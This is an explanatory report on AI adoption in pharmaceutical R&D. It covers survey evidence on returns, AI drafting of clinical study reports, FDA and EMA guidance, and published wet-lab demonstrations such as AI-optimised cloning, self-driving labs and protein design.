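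The Alliance's May poll, taken at the clinical trials congress, is milder contrary evidence. In it, 42% saw early signs of ROI, and 48% expected AI to have its greatest impact on cleaning and analysing data and drawing insights from it. This suggests that people who work on trials are finding some benefit, again largely in work with data. The 42% is compatible with London's 69%, because people can see early signs of ROI without a formal metric.

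Elsevier's results show that people can judge their own organisation generously. While 72% said AI was effectively integrated into R&D workflows, only 55% said their organisation used it regularly in R&D. If both percentages are shares of the same group, at least 17% of respondents said AI was effectively integrated in organisations that didn't use it regularly.

Vultr's 82% and Deloitte's 22% can both be right, because Vultr counted companies that were "scaling" AI, which can take years, while Deloitte counted executives who had successfully scaled it. Bain's standard was stricter, and its 20% had to combine consistent deployment with measurable value. Vultr also reported that 67% of life sciences organisations had better revenue or margins than their peers, according to R&D World. Two-thirds of an industry can't outperform the typical company in it, so either Vultr's sample leaned towards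 successful companies or many respondents overrated their own.

The accounting firm KPMG falls between the two camps. Its 2026 report describes life sciences companies moving from isolated experiments to company-wide adoption but struggling to get measurable value from it, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Life sciences firms move from AI pilots to scaled adoption* (2026). In an earlier KPMG report, 86% of respondents expected companies that embraced AI to gain a competitive edge, but many were not getting a high return on investment.

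### Is the pattern peculiar to life sciences?

The gap between using AI and profiting from it exists in most industries. In 2025, McKinsey found that 88% of organisations used AI and 39% reported an effect on profit. Buntz cited those figures to argue that drug companies were not unusual, and McKinsey's 2026 figures are almost the same. Only about 6% of respondents in 2026 attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and also described its impact as significant. That is roughly comparable to the 9% to 13% of life sciences leaders who reported large returns to Deloitte and Beghou, allowing for how much the questions differ.

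In Vultr's comparison, as reported by R&D World, 43% of life sciences organisations rated their AI maturity as "transformational", against 35% across industries. But only 67% of life sciences organisations claimed better revenue or margins than their peers, slightly below the 72% across industries.

McKinsey's data also suggest why individual benefits may not appear in a company's accounts. Most respondents felt more productive, but only 14% of those at organisations using AI said it had helped to shrink the workforce over the past year. Saving time raises profit only if the company cuts costs or uses the time to produce something it can sell.

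Drug research adds a much longer delay before any financial return. A compound that reaches trials sooner because of AI may not earn anything for a decade, so AI could be very useful in the wet lab today without affecting this year's profit. A lack of return is therefore weaker evidence against AI in a research laboratory than in a call centre.

McKinsey's survey has no figure comparable to the 1%, since most of the industries it covers have no wet labs. But it shows that AI's benefits extend beyond office work. Respondents most often reported cost savings in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. Some of those savings may come from better forecasts and schedules rather than from AI running machines.

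### What do respondents think is holding AI back?

When asked what their companies should prioritise, 59% of London delegates chose data and 22% chose people. Respondents to surveys of laboratories gave data similar weight. In Cenevo's survey, 55% called the lack of integration between systems their biggest problem in using data, and 42% said poor, excessive or badly managed data was blocking AI. In the Lab of the Future survey, 57% named data silos, stores of data that other teams can't easily reach, as an obstacle to making the best use of lab data.

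Both surveys suggest the data problem is easing. Cenevo's 42% was down from 54% a year earlier, and the Alliance's 57% was down nine points from 2023. Between the Alliance's 2024 and 2025 surveys, the share citing a lack of skilled people as a barrier to AI in the lab rose from 23% to 34%. If these trends are real, the London poll's 59% may be due as much to an audience of data specialists as to the state of the industry's data.

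The executives Bain surveyed, at successful and unsuccessful companies alike, ranked how staff adapt to new ways of working as the top barrier. Bain concluded that the tools "have not failed the other 80%" and that structures, behaviour and ambition were to blame. The Alliance drew a similar conclusion from the London poll, but neither set of answers can rule out that the tools are also too weak for some of the work.

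The results on regulation conflict more sharply. Only 9% of the Lab of the Future respondents saw it as a barrier to AI, down from 23% a year earlier, yet half of those polled at the clinical trials congress in May 2026 chose trust and regulatory uncertainty. Some difference is expected, because regulators oversee trials far more closely than early laboratory research. The Alliance also combined regulation with trust in a single answer in May, and trust may have attracted most of the votes. Trust is a common concern in other surveys too. Most of the researchers BioInformatics surveyed had trouble trusting AI's output, and at the Pistoia Alliance's Boston conference in late 2025, half of respondents named the lack of shared standards for verifying AI agents as the biggest barrier to adopting them.

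## Why did regulatory and reporting teams come out ahead?

Regulatory and reporting teams probably led the London poll because much of their work is turning finished results into long documents with a set format, which LLMs do well. The drug company Merck says AI has more than halved the hours its staff spend on the first draft of one such document. Such time savings are also easier to see than improvements at the bench, which probably helped the teams get 54% of the vote.

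### What these teams write

A clinical study report describes how a company ran a trial and what the trial found. It can be 300 pages long, according to *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, a customer story from Anthropic, which makes the LLM Claude. Medical writers draft the report from the protocol (the plan for the trial), the statistical analysis plan, and the tables, listings and figures of results. Merck (2025) describes teams of writers going through thousands of pages over months, resolving conflicting data and verifying results.

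Writers also produce patient narratives, short accounts of what happened to individual trial participants, for example after a serious side effect. A member of Lilly's scientific writing team said one narrative used to take at least four hours, according to the trade magazine Drug Discovery and Development. Timothy Martin of Yseop, which supplies Lilly with drafting software, said a large trial could need tens of thousands of narratives. At four hours each, 10,000 narratives would take 20 people about a year.

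The Alliance's Christian Baber told Buntz that searching and report writing are "where the highest value is right now" for LLMs. Study reports suit LLMs because the results are already in digital tables when writing starts, and the format barely changes from one trial to the next. People checked every draft long before AI arrived. Mistakes also do less damage in a draft, where they can be corrected, than at the bench, where a bad instruction can ruin a batch of samples.

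Companies also knew how long the work took before they automated it. Novo Nordisk's staff writers averaged 2.3 study reports a year, and Merck's first drafts took an average of 180 hours, so both companies had a baseline for judging the new tools.

### How a company drafts a report with AI

An LLM that writes from its training alone can produce a convincing figure that appears nowhere in the trial's results. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces that risk by giving the LLM the relevant sources each time it writes. Software first splits the source documents into short passages and indexes them, often by meaning as well as by exact words. To draft a paragraph on side effects, the tool searches the index and adds the best matches to the LLM's prompt, with an instruction to write from them. The company can use the same LLM for a new trial without retraining it. RAG still fails when the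 search finds the wrong table or the LLM misreads the right one.

Merck's drafting tool, iRAP, combines an LLM with fixed rules, according to AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025), an account of an outside test (MSD is Merck's name outside the US and Canada). Novo Nordisk's tool, NovoScribe, combines RAG with text that experts have already approved. Details differ between companies, but a careful process has six steps:

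1. **Retrieve the sources.** The writer selects the trial's protocol and tables, and the software extracts the passages and values that each section needs.
2. **Fill the template.** The tool inserts approved standard text and prompts the LLM to write the rest. iRAP has a library of prompts and produces a draft in 14 sections, from the synopsis to the conclusions.
3. **Link each statement to its source.** A reviewer can then go straight from a sentence to the table behind it.
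4. **Check the numbers.** Software compares the figures in the text with those in the tables and flags any that differ.
5. **Review the draft.** Medical writers, statisticians and physicians correct errors and decide whether the interpretation is fair.
6. **Sign off.** Named people approve the final version, and the company takes responsibility for it.

Templates make the output more predictable but less flexible. Buntz reports that when the Pistoia Alliance studied ways to query databases in ordinary language, templates reached 100% accuracy but were rigid and hard to scale. That rigidity matters less for documents that have the same sections every time.

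### How much time does it save?

Merck published its own measurements. Novo Nordisk's come from two of its suppliers, Anthropic and MongoDB, the latter in *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*. McKinsey's *Unlocking peak operational performance in clinical development with artificial intelligence* gives a third set and also estimates the time to a finished report.

| Source | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
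| Merck | Staff hours to a first draft that people have fully reviewed | 180 | 80 |
| Merck | Calendar time to a first draft | 2 to 3 weeks | 3 to 4 days |
| Anthropic, on Novo Nordisk | Time to produce the documentation | More than 10 weeks | 10 minutes |
| MongoDB, on Novo Nordisk | Time to create a study report | 12 weeks | 10 minutes |
| McKinsey, on an unnamed company | Staff hours to a first draft | 200 | 100 |
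| McKinsey, on an unnamed company | Calendar time to a first draft | 3 weeks | 3 days |
| McKinsey, general estimate | Calendar time for the whole report | 8 to 14 weeks | 5 to 8 weeks |

Merck's 80 hours is the most informative figure because it includes human review. The tool can produce its draft in as little as five minutes, so almost all of the 80 hours is human work. Merck averaged its figures over "multiple studies" without saying how many.

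The LLM doesn't account for the whole saving. McKinsey, which spent 18 months developing the tool with Merck, says the two companies also redesigned processes and roles and retrained the writers. Merck also appears to have had more people working on each report at once, which reduces the number of days needed with or without AI. If the company counted working days, 180 hours over two to three weeks is 12 to 18 staff hours a day, while 80 hours over three to four days is 20 to 27.

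Novo Nordisk's ten minutes is the time the software takes to generate a document. The earlier figure of ten or twelve weeks probably included people's work, since Anthropic describes the old process as months of writing, reviews, rewrites and approvals. In the same customer story, a Novo Nordisk director says Claude cut writing times by 90%. That would reduce ten weeks to one, which is more believable than ten minutes.

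According to McKinsey's figures, AI cuts the time to a first draft by about 85%, but the time to a finished report by only about 40%. People still have to discuss what the results mean, and reviewers may be busy with other trials. A complete submission takes longer still, because it combines many study reports with laboratory and manufacturing data, and one late document can delay the whole submission.

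Each of these figures comes from a company that uses, sells or helped to build the tool, and companies rarely publicise disappointing projects. Yseop gave a lower figure for its own market. Martin said cuts of 50% to 70% were possible for large documents, but the typical saving in drafting a study report is around 30%. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a saving of between a third and a half of the staff time for a first draft, and Merck's 56% seems a good result.

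### What goes wrong, and who catches it?

A reviewer can easily recognise some errors by checking the source. Resaro, the company that tested iRAP, looked for invented details, conclusions that the results didn't support, values in the wrong order and omissions of critical information. Reviewers can miss subtler errors even when they compare a draft with the tables. Making Pharma Industry's *AI in pharma* warns of imprecise nuances, unproven causal links and wording that sounds plausible but is weak from a regulatory perspective. For example, if a table shows more headaches among people who took the drug than among those who took a placebo, a draft that says the drug caused the headaches may be wrong even if every number is right.

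Resaro had a second LLM compare each generated paragraph with its source, and people then reviewed the paragraphs it flagged. The AI Verify Foundation reports that this LLM was generally reliable, but the test covered a single study report and the published account gives no error rate. Reviewing only flagged paragraphs also reveals little about errors the second LLM missed.

The test had a more basic weakness. Resaro couldn't get the original protocol and tables, so it reconstructed them from the report iRAP had generated. It could therefore check whether the report's text agreed with its tables, but not whether iRAP had copied those tables correctly or left one out.

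Merck says its tool halved the number of errors in drafts, counting mistakes in data, messaging, citations, terminology and typography. That total could halve because the tool makes fewer typing mistakes, even if it gets just as many results wrong. McKinsey says such tools can reach 98% accuracy or more, with fewer errors than human writers make. If 98% accuracy means that 98 out of 100 statements are correct, a report with 5,000 statements would still contain 100 errors for people to find.

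The job of a medical writer therefore shifts from writing towards checking. Checking may be harder than it sounds, because a fluent draft gives few hints about where the errors are. Baber told Buntz that a scientist who invents a reference and defends it is likely to be fired, while a model faces no such penalty. He also said that models can't judge when work is regulatory and needs extra care.

Novo Nordisk's review cycles have halved, which Anthropic attributes to reviewers' growing satisfaction with the drafts. Better drafts could explain the drop, but so could reviewers trusting the tool more and reading less closely. A company could tell the two apart by planting a few errors in a draft and counting how many its reviewers catch.

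### What do regulators require?

The US has no final guidance on AI in drug submissions. FDA published *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* as a draft in January 2025. It is not among the final guidances in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers January to 20 October 2026, and the agency's page on AI in drug development still listed it as a draft in June.

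Even a final version might change little for medical writers. The draft excludes AI that a company uses for "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. It is aimed at AI that produces evidence, such as a model that predicts how the body will process a drug. For these models the FDA proposes seven steps:

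1. Define the question.
2. Define the model's role in answering it.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that role.

This process would normally not cover an LLM that rewords a table, but it would probably cover one that decides which patients to leave out of an analysis, because those exclusions could change the results. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

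The draft also excludes drug discovery, so it can't be the reason regulatory writing is ahead of early laboratory research. It could matter for later laboratory work, such as safety studies in cells and animals, where AI may produce evidence that the company submits.

The FDA's next steps are uncertain. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have all left, although the acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in July the agency's drug centre expanded its plans for the year to include guidance on software assurance for AI in manufacturing and clinical investigations. FDA staff also have an LLM, Elsa, to help write and summarise reports, so both the applicant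 and the FDA may now be using AI on an application.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) addresses AI-written text more directly. Its 2024 reflection paper calls for quality checks to ensure that AI-generated product information, the official text for prescribers and patients, is factually and syntactically correct, according to LexBlog's *EMA adopts reflection paper on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). In both 2024 and 2025, companies told the agency they were using or exploring generative AI to draft submissions, according to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026).

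The EMA and FDA published ten joint principles on AI in January 2026, including validation in proportion to risk. They aren't legally binding but will increasingly shape what regulators expect, according to *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke. In notes from a June meeting with industry, the EMA (2026) gives 2027 as the target for completing more detailed guidance on AI in clinical development.

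### Are the gains larger, or just easier to see?

Regulatory teams may have won the vote partly because their gains are easy to see. A study report has an owner, a deadline and a known cost, so a company can tell within weeks whether AI has sped it up. McKinsey values the faster report at roughly $15 million to $30 million per drug. In research, the main benefit of AI might be a better choice of compounds, which would show up years later as fewer failures in trials. Without clear metrics, most London voters probably judged by the gains they could see.

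Some evidence suggests a larger but slower gain. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes small biopharma companies whose AI-enabled drug programmes had a 75% success rate in Phase I trials, substantially better than comparable programmes without AI. The two groups performed about equally in Phase II, so AI doesn't seem to have merely postponed the failures.

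Such an improvement could be worth far more than a faster report. If AI raised Phase I success from 50% to 75% and later success rates stayed the same, the same number of compounds entering trials would produce 50% more approved drugs. But Roland cautions that the group of AI-enabled programmes is small, and too few have reached the end of Phase III to analyse. Most also used AI to design molecules, typically against already known targets, and such programmes may have been more likely to succeed from the start.

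Visibility is a weaker explanation for routine bench work, because laboratories also count samples and turnaround times, often in a LIMS. If AI had halved the time for a common assay, the laboratory's manager would probably have noticed as quickly as the head of medical writing would notice a similar gain in their own team. A large gain could most easily go unnoticed in the choice of experiments, but that is largely dry-lab work, so delegates who did notice one might have credited it to research analysis.

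## What has AI been shown to do in the wet lab?

AI has improved several laboratory experiments, mostly by choosing what to test or changing the instructions, while people or robots handled the samples. The largest reported gain was a 79-fold rise in the efficiency of DNA cloning, which means more correct clones from the same amount of DNA, not faster work. Evidence that AI helps people with hands-on work is weaker. Companies have also demonstrated much more than they appear to use routinely.

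Researchers can use AI at several stages of an experiment. It can choose which experiment to run, based on published papers or earlier results. It can write or correct the protocol, and it can read the images and spectra that instruments produce. It can also guide the person doing the work or write the commands for a robot that does it instead.

### What did the 79-fold gain multiply?

In her article on the London poll, Rock-Torcivia cited the cloning result as a sign that AI may soon add value in the wet lab. In molecular cloning, researchers copy DNA by joining pieces of it into a ring and putting the ring into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. Drug researchers do this routinely, for example to produce a protein they want to study.

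OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. The LLM GPT-5 proposed eight to ten changes at a time to a standard commercial method for joining DNA. Scientists tried each one, counted the bacterial colonies that grew and gave GPT-5 the best results before it proposed the next batch. They used fixed prompts and offered no scientific advice. They tested 44 versions over five rounds. Separately, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, which the scientists tested in a single round.

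The best new joining method produced 2.6 times as many clones as the standard one, and the best way of getting DNA into bacteria produced 36 times as many. Together they produced 79 times as many clones with the correct DNA sequence from a fixed amount of starting DNA. This is closer to the product of the two gains (about 94) than to their sum (about 39), although OpenAI calls the combined effect "additive".

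Most of the improvement therefore came from the simpler change, which was to how the scientists prepared the bacteria. OpenAI acknowledges that other researchers had already reported a similar approach. The 2.6-fold gain came from the more original idea, a pair of proteins that OpenAI believes nobody had combined in a practical laboratory method. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

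The scientists first measured each version only once. Many of the eight best joining reactions did less well when retested, as usually happens when people pick the highest of many noisy results. The final figures are more reliable because they come from three independent experiments and the team confirmed the clones by sequencing.

OpenAI gives no figure for working time, and getting 79 times as many clones doesn't cut the work by the same factor. A round of cloning took a day or two in this set-up, and having more bacteria doesn't make them grow faster. A researcher who needs one piece of DNA usually gets enough colonies from the standard method and checks a few. The new protocol would probably save that researcher no time, and the extra stage in the joining reaction would add some.

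The 79-fold gain could save time for teams that need huge numbers of different clones, such as those screening variants of a protein. If a standard reaction yields 50,000 clones, a team that needs a million would have to run 20 reactions, but one reaction with the full gain would be enough. The team would save materials and some hours of handling, though it would still have to wait for the bacteria to grow and then test the variants.

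### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's automated laboratory

People did the bench work in the cloning experiment. In a self-driving lab, robots do most of it, and software chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last. Many such labs use a statistical optimiser, a program that fits a model to the results so far and picks the next test where the predicted outcome is best or least certain. An LLM can also draw on what it learned from published research and suggest an ingredient that nobody had listed.

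OpenAI tried this with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs an automated laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how they used the laboratory to make protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein with the contents of broken-open cells, so nobody has to grow living cells for each new protein. The mixture has many ingredients that affect one another, so it is hard to improve by intuition.

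GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions, with 78 different mixtures per plate and four copies of each. A program checked each design and rejected any that the laboratory couldn't physically carry out. Robots then mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured the protein by its fluorescence. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

The team ran six rounds in six months, testing 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The paper also gives totals of 36,000 mixtures and more than 580 plates, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) repeats. The table compares the cheapest mixture with the previous best, a recipe another research group published in 2025. The new cost per litre follows from the other two figures in its column.

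| Measure | Earlier recipe | Cheapest new mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein per litre | 2.39 g | 3.04 g | +27% |
| Materials per litre | $1,676 | about $1,283 | −23% |
| Materials per gram of protein | $698 | $422 | −40% |

Only part of the 40% saving came from GPT-5's designs. Cell contents and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, and Ginkgo's standard set-up used less of both in every reaction, whatever GPT-5 designed. The other ingredients cost less than $168 per litre in the earlier recipe, so even getting them free would explain less than half of the $393 fall in cost per litre. GPT-5 deserves some credit for mixtures that yielded more protein from less of the expensive material.

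After the third round, staff also improved the DNA and the way they prepared the cell contents. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper with the earlier recipe. Results then improved sharply, but nobody can say how much each change contributed. GPT-5 had suggested several of the earlier recipe's important ingredients before seeing the paper, so it didn't simply copy the recipe.

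Smith and colleagues also took the earlier recipe's results from the published paper instead of running it on their own equipment, so differences between the laboratories could account for some of the gain. They report no test of a statistical optimiser or human scientists using the same robots and number of attempts. The study shows that an LLM can successfully direct a long series of experiments, but not that it does so better than the alternatives.

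Ginkgo's staff still wrote the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and adjusted several solutions by hand after GPT-5 noted that copies of the same reaction varied too much. GPT-5 made few serious mistakes once the checks were in place. Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, and on one of them a unit-conversion error left only two sugars in each reaction.

OpenAI cautions that it demonstrated the savings on only one protein, a fluorescent one that is easy to measure. Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins and detected nine, six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory test. The mixture may therefore need adjusting for each protein.

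The saving is in materials rather than time, and comes to about 28 cents for a scientist who needs a milligram of protein. It matters more to an automated laboratory that runs thousands of reactions and spends more on materials than on staff.

### How does AI give a robot instructions?

GPT-5 chose the mixtures at Ginkgo, but it didn't plan the robots' movements. Other projects use AI for that step. Red Queen Bio and the company Robot on Rails built a robot that takes a cloning protocol written in ordinary English. An LLM converts the text into actions, a camera system finds the tubes and plates, and a third program plans the movements.

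OpenAI compared this robot with people, using one of GPT-5's early cloning protocols. The protocol produced 2.39 times as many colonies as the standard method when people ran it, and 2.13 times as many when the robot did. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did, so even with the improved protocol it got roughly a fifth as many as a person using the standard one. The robot may be good enough for comparing protocols, but not for producing large numbers of clones.

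Programming a robot can take scientists a long time. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) calls setting up an experiment on one of the laboratory's robots "surprisingly slow". The US government laboratory developed AutoLabs, an AI agent that translates a scientist's goals into the robot's language. Such a tool can shorten the preparation but not the reactions themselves.

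Jiang and 13 co-authors (2026) built ProtoPilot, a group of cooperating agents that converts biological protocols into code for laboratory devices. They assessed it on 294 tasks based on 98 established protocols, using the judgement of laboratory experts, checks of whether a device could run the code, and real experiments. The experiments matter most for the wet lab, because a protocol can look right to experts and run on a device without producing the right result.

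### Can AI choose better experiments?

AI can save bench work without running experiments itself if it reduces the number of failed tests. In the clearest example, *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic had two versions of Claude design small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein, as many medicines do. Claude ran existing specialist design programs and picked the most promising candidates, working for one or two days per session with almost no human help. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the designs.

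Of 1,320 designs, 354 stuck to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. Anthropic excluded a sixteenth target because the measurements were inconclusive. Success rates ranged from 23% to 35%, depending on the model and on whether it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%. To find ten designs that work, a laboratory would have to test about 83 at a 12% success rate and about 29 at 35%.

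Anthropic calculated the usual rate from a public database, which covers other targets and methods, so the comparison is rough. Adaptyv had run a design competition for one of the targets, which allows a closer comparison. Claude's success rate on that target was 40%, against 3.7% for the entrants. Claude had the advantage of working later, with access to the internet and published research, although Anthropic required it to check that its designs were original.

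Claude also had up to 12,500 hours of computing time on high-end chips for each session that covered several targets. Specialists have traditionally taken weeks or months to design proteins for each target, so using Claude could save them a lot of time. The laboratory tests still took weeks. Adaptyv's automated equipment runs the same kinds of test faster and more cheaply than scientists working by hand, whether a person or an AI designed the protein. Anthropic also notes that a protein that binds well is only a first step towards a drug.

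Anthropic's next announcement had a wider gap between searching and testing. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a system found in the DNA of viruses. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists adapted for editing genes. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) describes how about 950 Claude agents searched a huge DNA database. The search took 21 hours, but in early October, about two weeks after the announcement, nobody yet knew what the system did.

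Two weeks is very little time for that kind of work. Biologists first noticed CRISPR's repeated sequences in 1987 but didn't show by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria until 2007. Anthropic set up its own laboratory for such experiments and has since published the first 3D structure of a vault particle, a large protein assembly, from prokaryotic cells (simple cells such as bacteria). Claude helped at each step.

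Credit for the enzyme system is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found essentially the same system but hadn't published it, according to *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026). The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that the team had shared its research with Claude. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them. Mestre didn't accuse the company of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that its scientists had guided the search more than they suggested, which would make the discovery weaker evidence that AI can choose what to investigate by itself.

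### Reading what the instruments produce

Instruments turn a sample into data that someone has to interpret. Image software can learn from labelled pictures to count cells or spot unhealthy ones. Chemists spend much of their time on spectra, patterns of peaks that reveal what a sample contains. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) shows how the hydrogen atoms in a molecule are arranged, so chemists use it to confirm they have made the right compound. Liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) separates a sample into its parts and weighs the molecules in each, which shows how pure the sample is.

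Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw NMR and LC-MS files for one routine sample from a contract laboratory, with a short request in plain language. Claude worked on both at once and returned the results in 23 and 19 minutes. It calculated a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%, and its hydrogen counts were also close to the laboratory's. It first reported that four peaks had disappeared in a follow-up test, then checked its work and corrected the number to two.

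It's less clear how much time this saved. Anthropic says a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour per sample, but this laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on processing for each NMR spectrum. Its LC-MS report was ready about two hours after the sample went into the instrument. The full written report took four days, which Anthropic attributes partly to other work in between. Claude could shorten that delay if a chemist trusted its answer, but it would save much less time if the chemist rechecked every peak.

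Drug companies use AI more cautiously for this kind of work. The Alliance's Christian Baber told Buntz that they have it write code to convert instrument data but don't yet let it convert the data directly. Code gives the same answer every time, and a company can test and approve it once. Claude also wrote reusable code for reading the LC-MS files, which may be more useful to a regulated laboratory than a single fast analysis.

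### Can AI help the person at the bench?

Much of what a skilled scientist knows never gets into a written protocol. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) describes an AI system that researchers at the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry in Germany built to record some of this knowledge in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. A scientist films a procedure while explaining it aloud, and agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models turn the video and speech into a written protocol within minutes. Human raters gave the protocols for ten procedures an average of 4.1 out of 5.

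The system can also check a video of someone's lab work against the protocol and flag mistakes. In a test, a scientist deliberately made 70 errors across 28 experiments with a total of 421 steps. The system caught 74% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct, which implies about 52 errors caught, 18 missed and 75 false alarms.

It caught 91% of skipped steps, but only 53% of subtle mistakes in carrying out a step and 38% of steps done in the wrong order. It also had trouble telling similar pieces of equipment apart and following quick movements. A trainee might still find it useful for spotting a forgotten step, since each check took about two minutes and cost less than a dollar. But it was wrong more often than right, so an experienced scientist would soon tire of it.

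Skowronek and colleagues tested the system only in the laboratory where they developed it. They also checked recordings of finished work, so the system could explain a failed experiment but not prevent it. They expect later versions to give advice as people work. Baber, who is enthusiastic about combining video, sound and text, told Buntz that "we're beginning to get there".

A randomised trial is a better test of whether access to AI makes people more successful in the laboratory. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran one to find out whether LLMs could help untrained people acquire biology skills that might be misused. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use LLMs and the internet, and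 the other 76 could use the internet without LLMs. Both groups spent eight weeks on a series of laboratory tasks, and the assessors didn't know who had used an LLM.

Only four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the LLM group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with LLMs and 19% without, and experts in a separate forecasting study had also expected a clear advantage for the LLM group.

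Results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable. In cell culture, 69% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added later, LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included no benefit.

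People in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single LLM. A video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like, or how to hold a tool, better than text can. The LLMs often gave wrong information on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. In the LLM group, people's belief that the models were helping declined during the trial.

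The trial ran from June to August 2025, with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The LLM group had GPT-5 only for the last weeks. Newer models might do better, particularly at the tasks where wrong answers held people back. Trained scientists might also benefit more, because they can ask better questions and spot bad advice. The result is therefore a poor guide to how much AI could help a drug company's bench scientists today. But it is a good reason not to assume that an LLM that does well in written biology tests will help as much in the laboratory.

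### Which of these uses are routine?

A use is routine only if people who didn't develop the tool rely on it in their ordinary work. The cloning and protein production results don't meet that standard. Both came from projects that tested what GPT-5 could do, on systems the teams chose partly because they were easy to measure. The companies that made the models or ran the robots published the results themselves, and they had good reason to choose tasks on which AI would do well.

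Analysing data is the use closest to routine, and it was also the most common use in the laboratory surveys. Baber's examples, such as checking spectra and flagging purity problems, are similar to Anthropic's test but less ambitious. He told Buntz that more and more vendors are adding agents to laboratory software. In the simplest cases, these agents replace older programs that automated repetitive computer tasks, a change he called "not a big thing".

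Companies already sell access to automated laboratories. Adaptyv lets people and AI agents submit protein sequences online, and its machines make and test the proteins. A drug company could get value from such a service with or without AI. The same is true of Ginkgo's robots, which would have mixed and measured tens of thousands of reactions just as quickly if a person had designed the reactions.

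### Would the London poll have counted them as wet lab?

Delegates would probably have counted many of these gains under research analysis or under "automating scientific workflows and experiments", which got 13%. The table shows which option a delegate might have chosen for each result if their own company had achieved it.

| Result | What AI did | Who or what handled the samples | Likeliest answer |
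|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (OpenAI) | Proposed changes to the protocol | Scientists | Wet lab |
| Protein production (Smith and colleagues) | Designed mixtures and analysed results | Robots, loaded by staff | Automating workflows and experiments |
| AutoLabs (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory) | Wrote instructions for robots | Robots | Automating workflows and experiments |
| Protein design (Anthropic) | Chose which proteins to test | Outside laboratories | Research analysis |
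| NMR and LC-MS (Anthropic) | Interpreted the data | A contract laboratory | Research analysis |
| Video guidance (Skowronek and colleagues) | Wrote protocols and flagged mistakes | Scientists | Wet lab |

"Wet lab" is the most natural answer only for the uses in which people did the bench work. A self-driving lab is also a wet lab, but "automating experiments" describes it more precisely. If delegates had to pick one answer, those from companies where robots did more of the bench work were less likely to choose the wet lab.

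Some of the 13% may fall outside the wet lab. "Scientific workflows" could also include moving results between databases, ordering supplies or scheduling instruments, which most companies can automate more easily than experiments. Without the exact question, we can't tell how much of the 13% refers to automated experiments and how much to these other tasks.

The published demonstrations can't have added much to either figure. Several of them, including AutoLabs and both of Anthropic's announcements, came after the April vote. Delegates were also probably thinking of their own organisations, and a cloning result from OpenAI doesn't benefit a team at Roche or Pfizer until someone there uses it.

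## What limits the use of AI in the wet lab?

Much of what scientists learn in the laboratory never reaches an AI model in a usable form, which is one reason 59% of London delegates wanted companies to put data first. Better data wouldn't remove the other limits, which include slow cell growth, expensive robots and scientists' reluctance to hand over their experiments. The Alliance has also contradicted itself on whether the models are good enough, and the evidence suggests that this depends on the task. Models can choose experiments well when they have complete data, but they have more trouble following physical work.

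### How does a result get lost?

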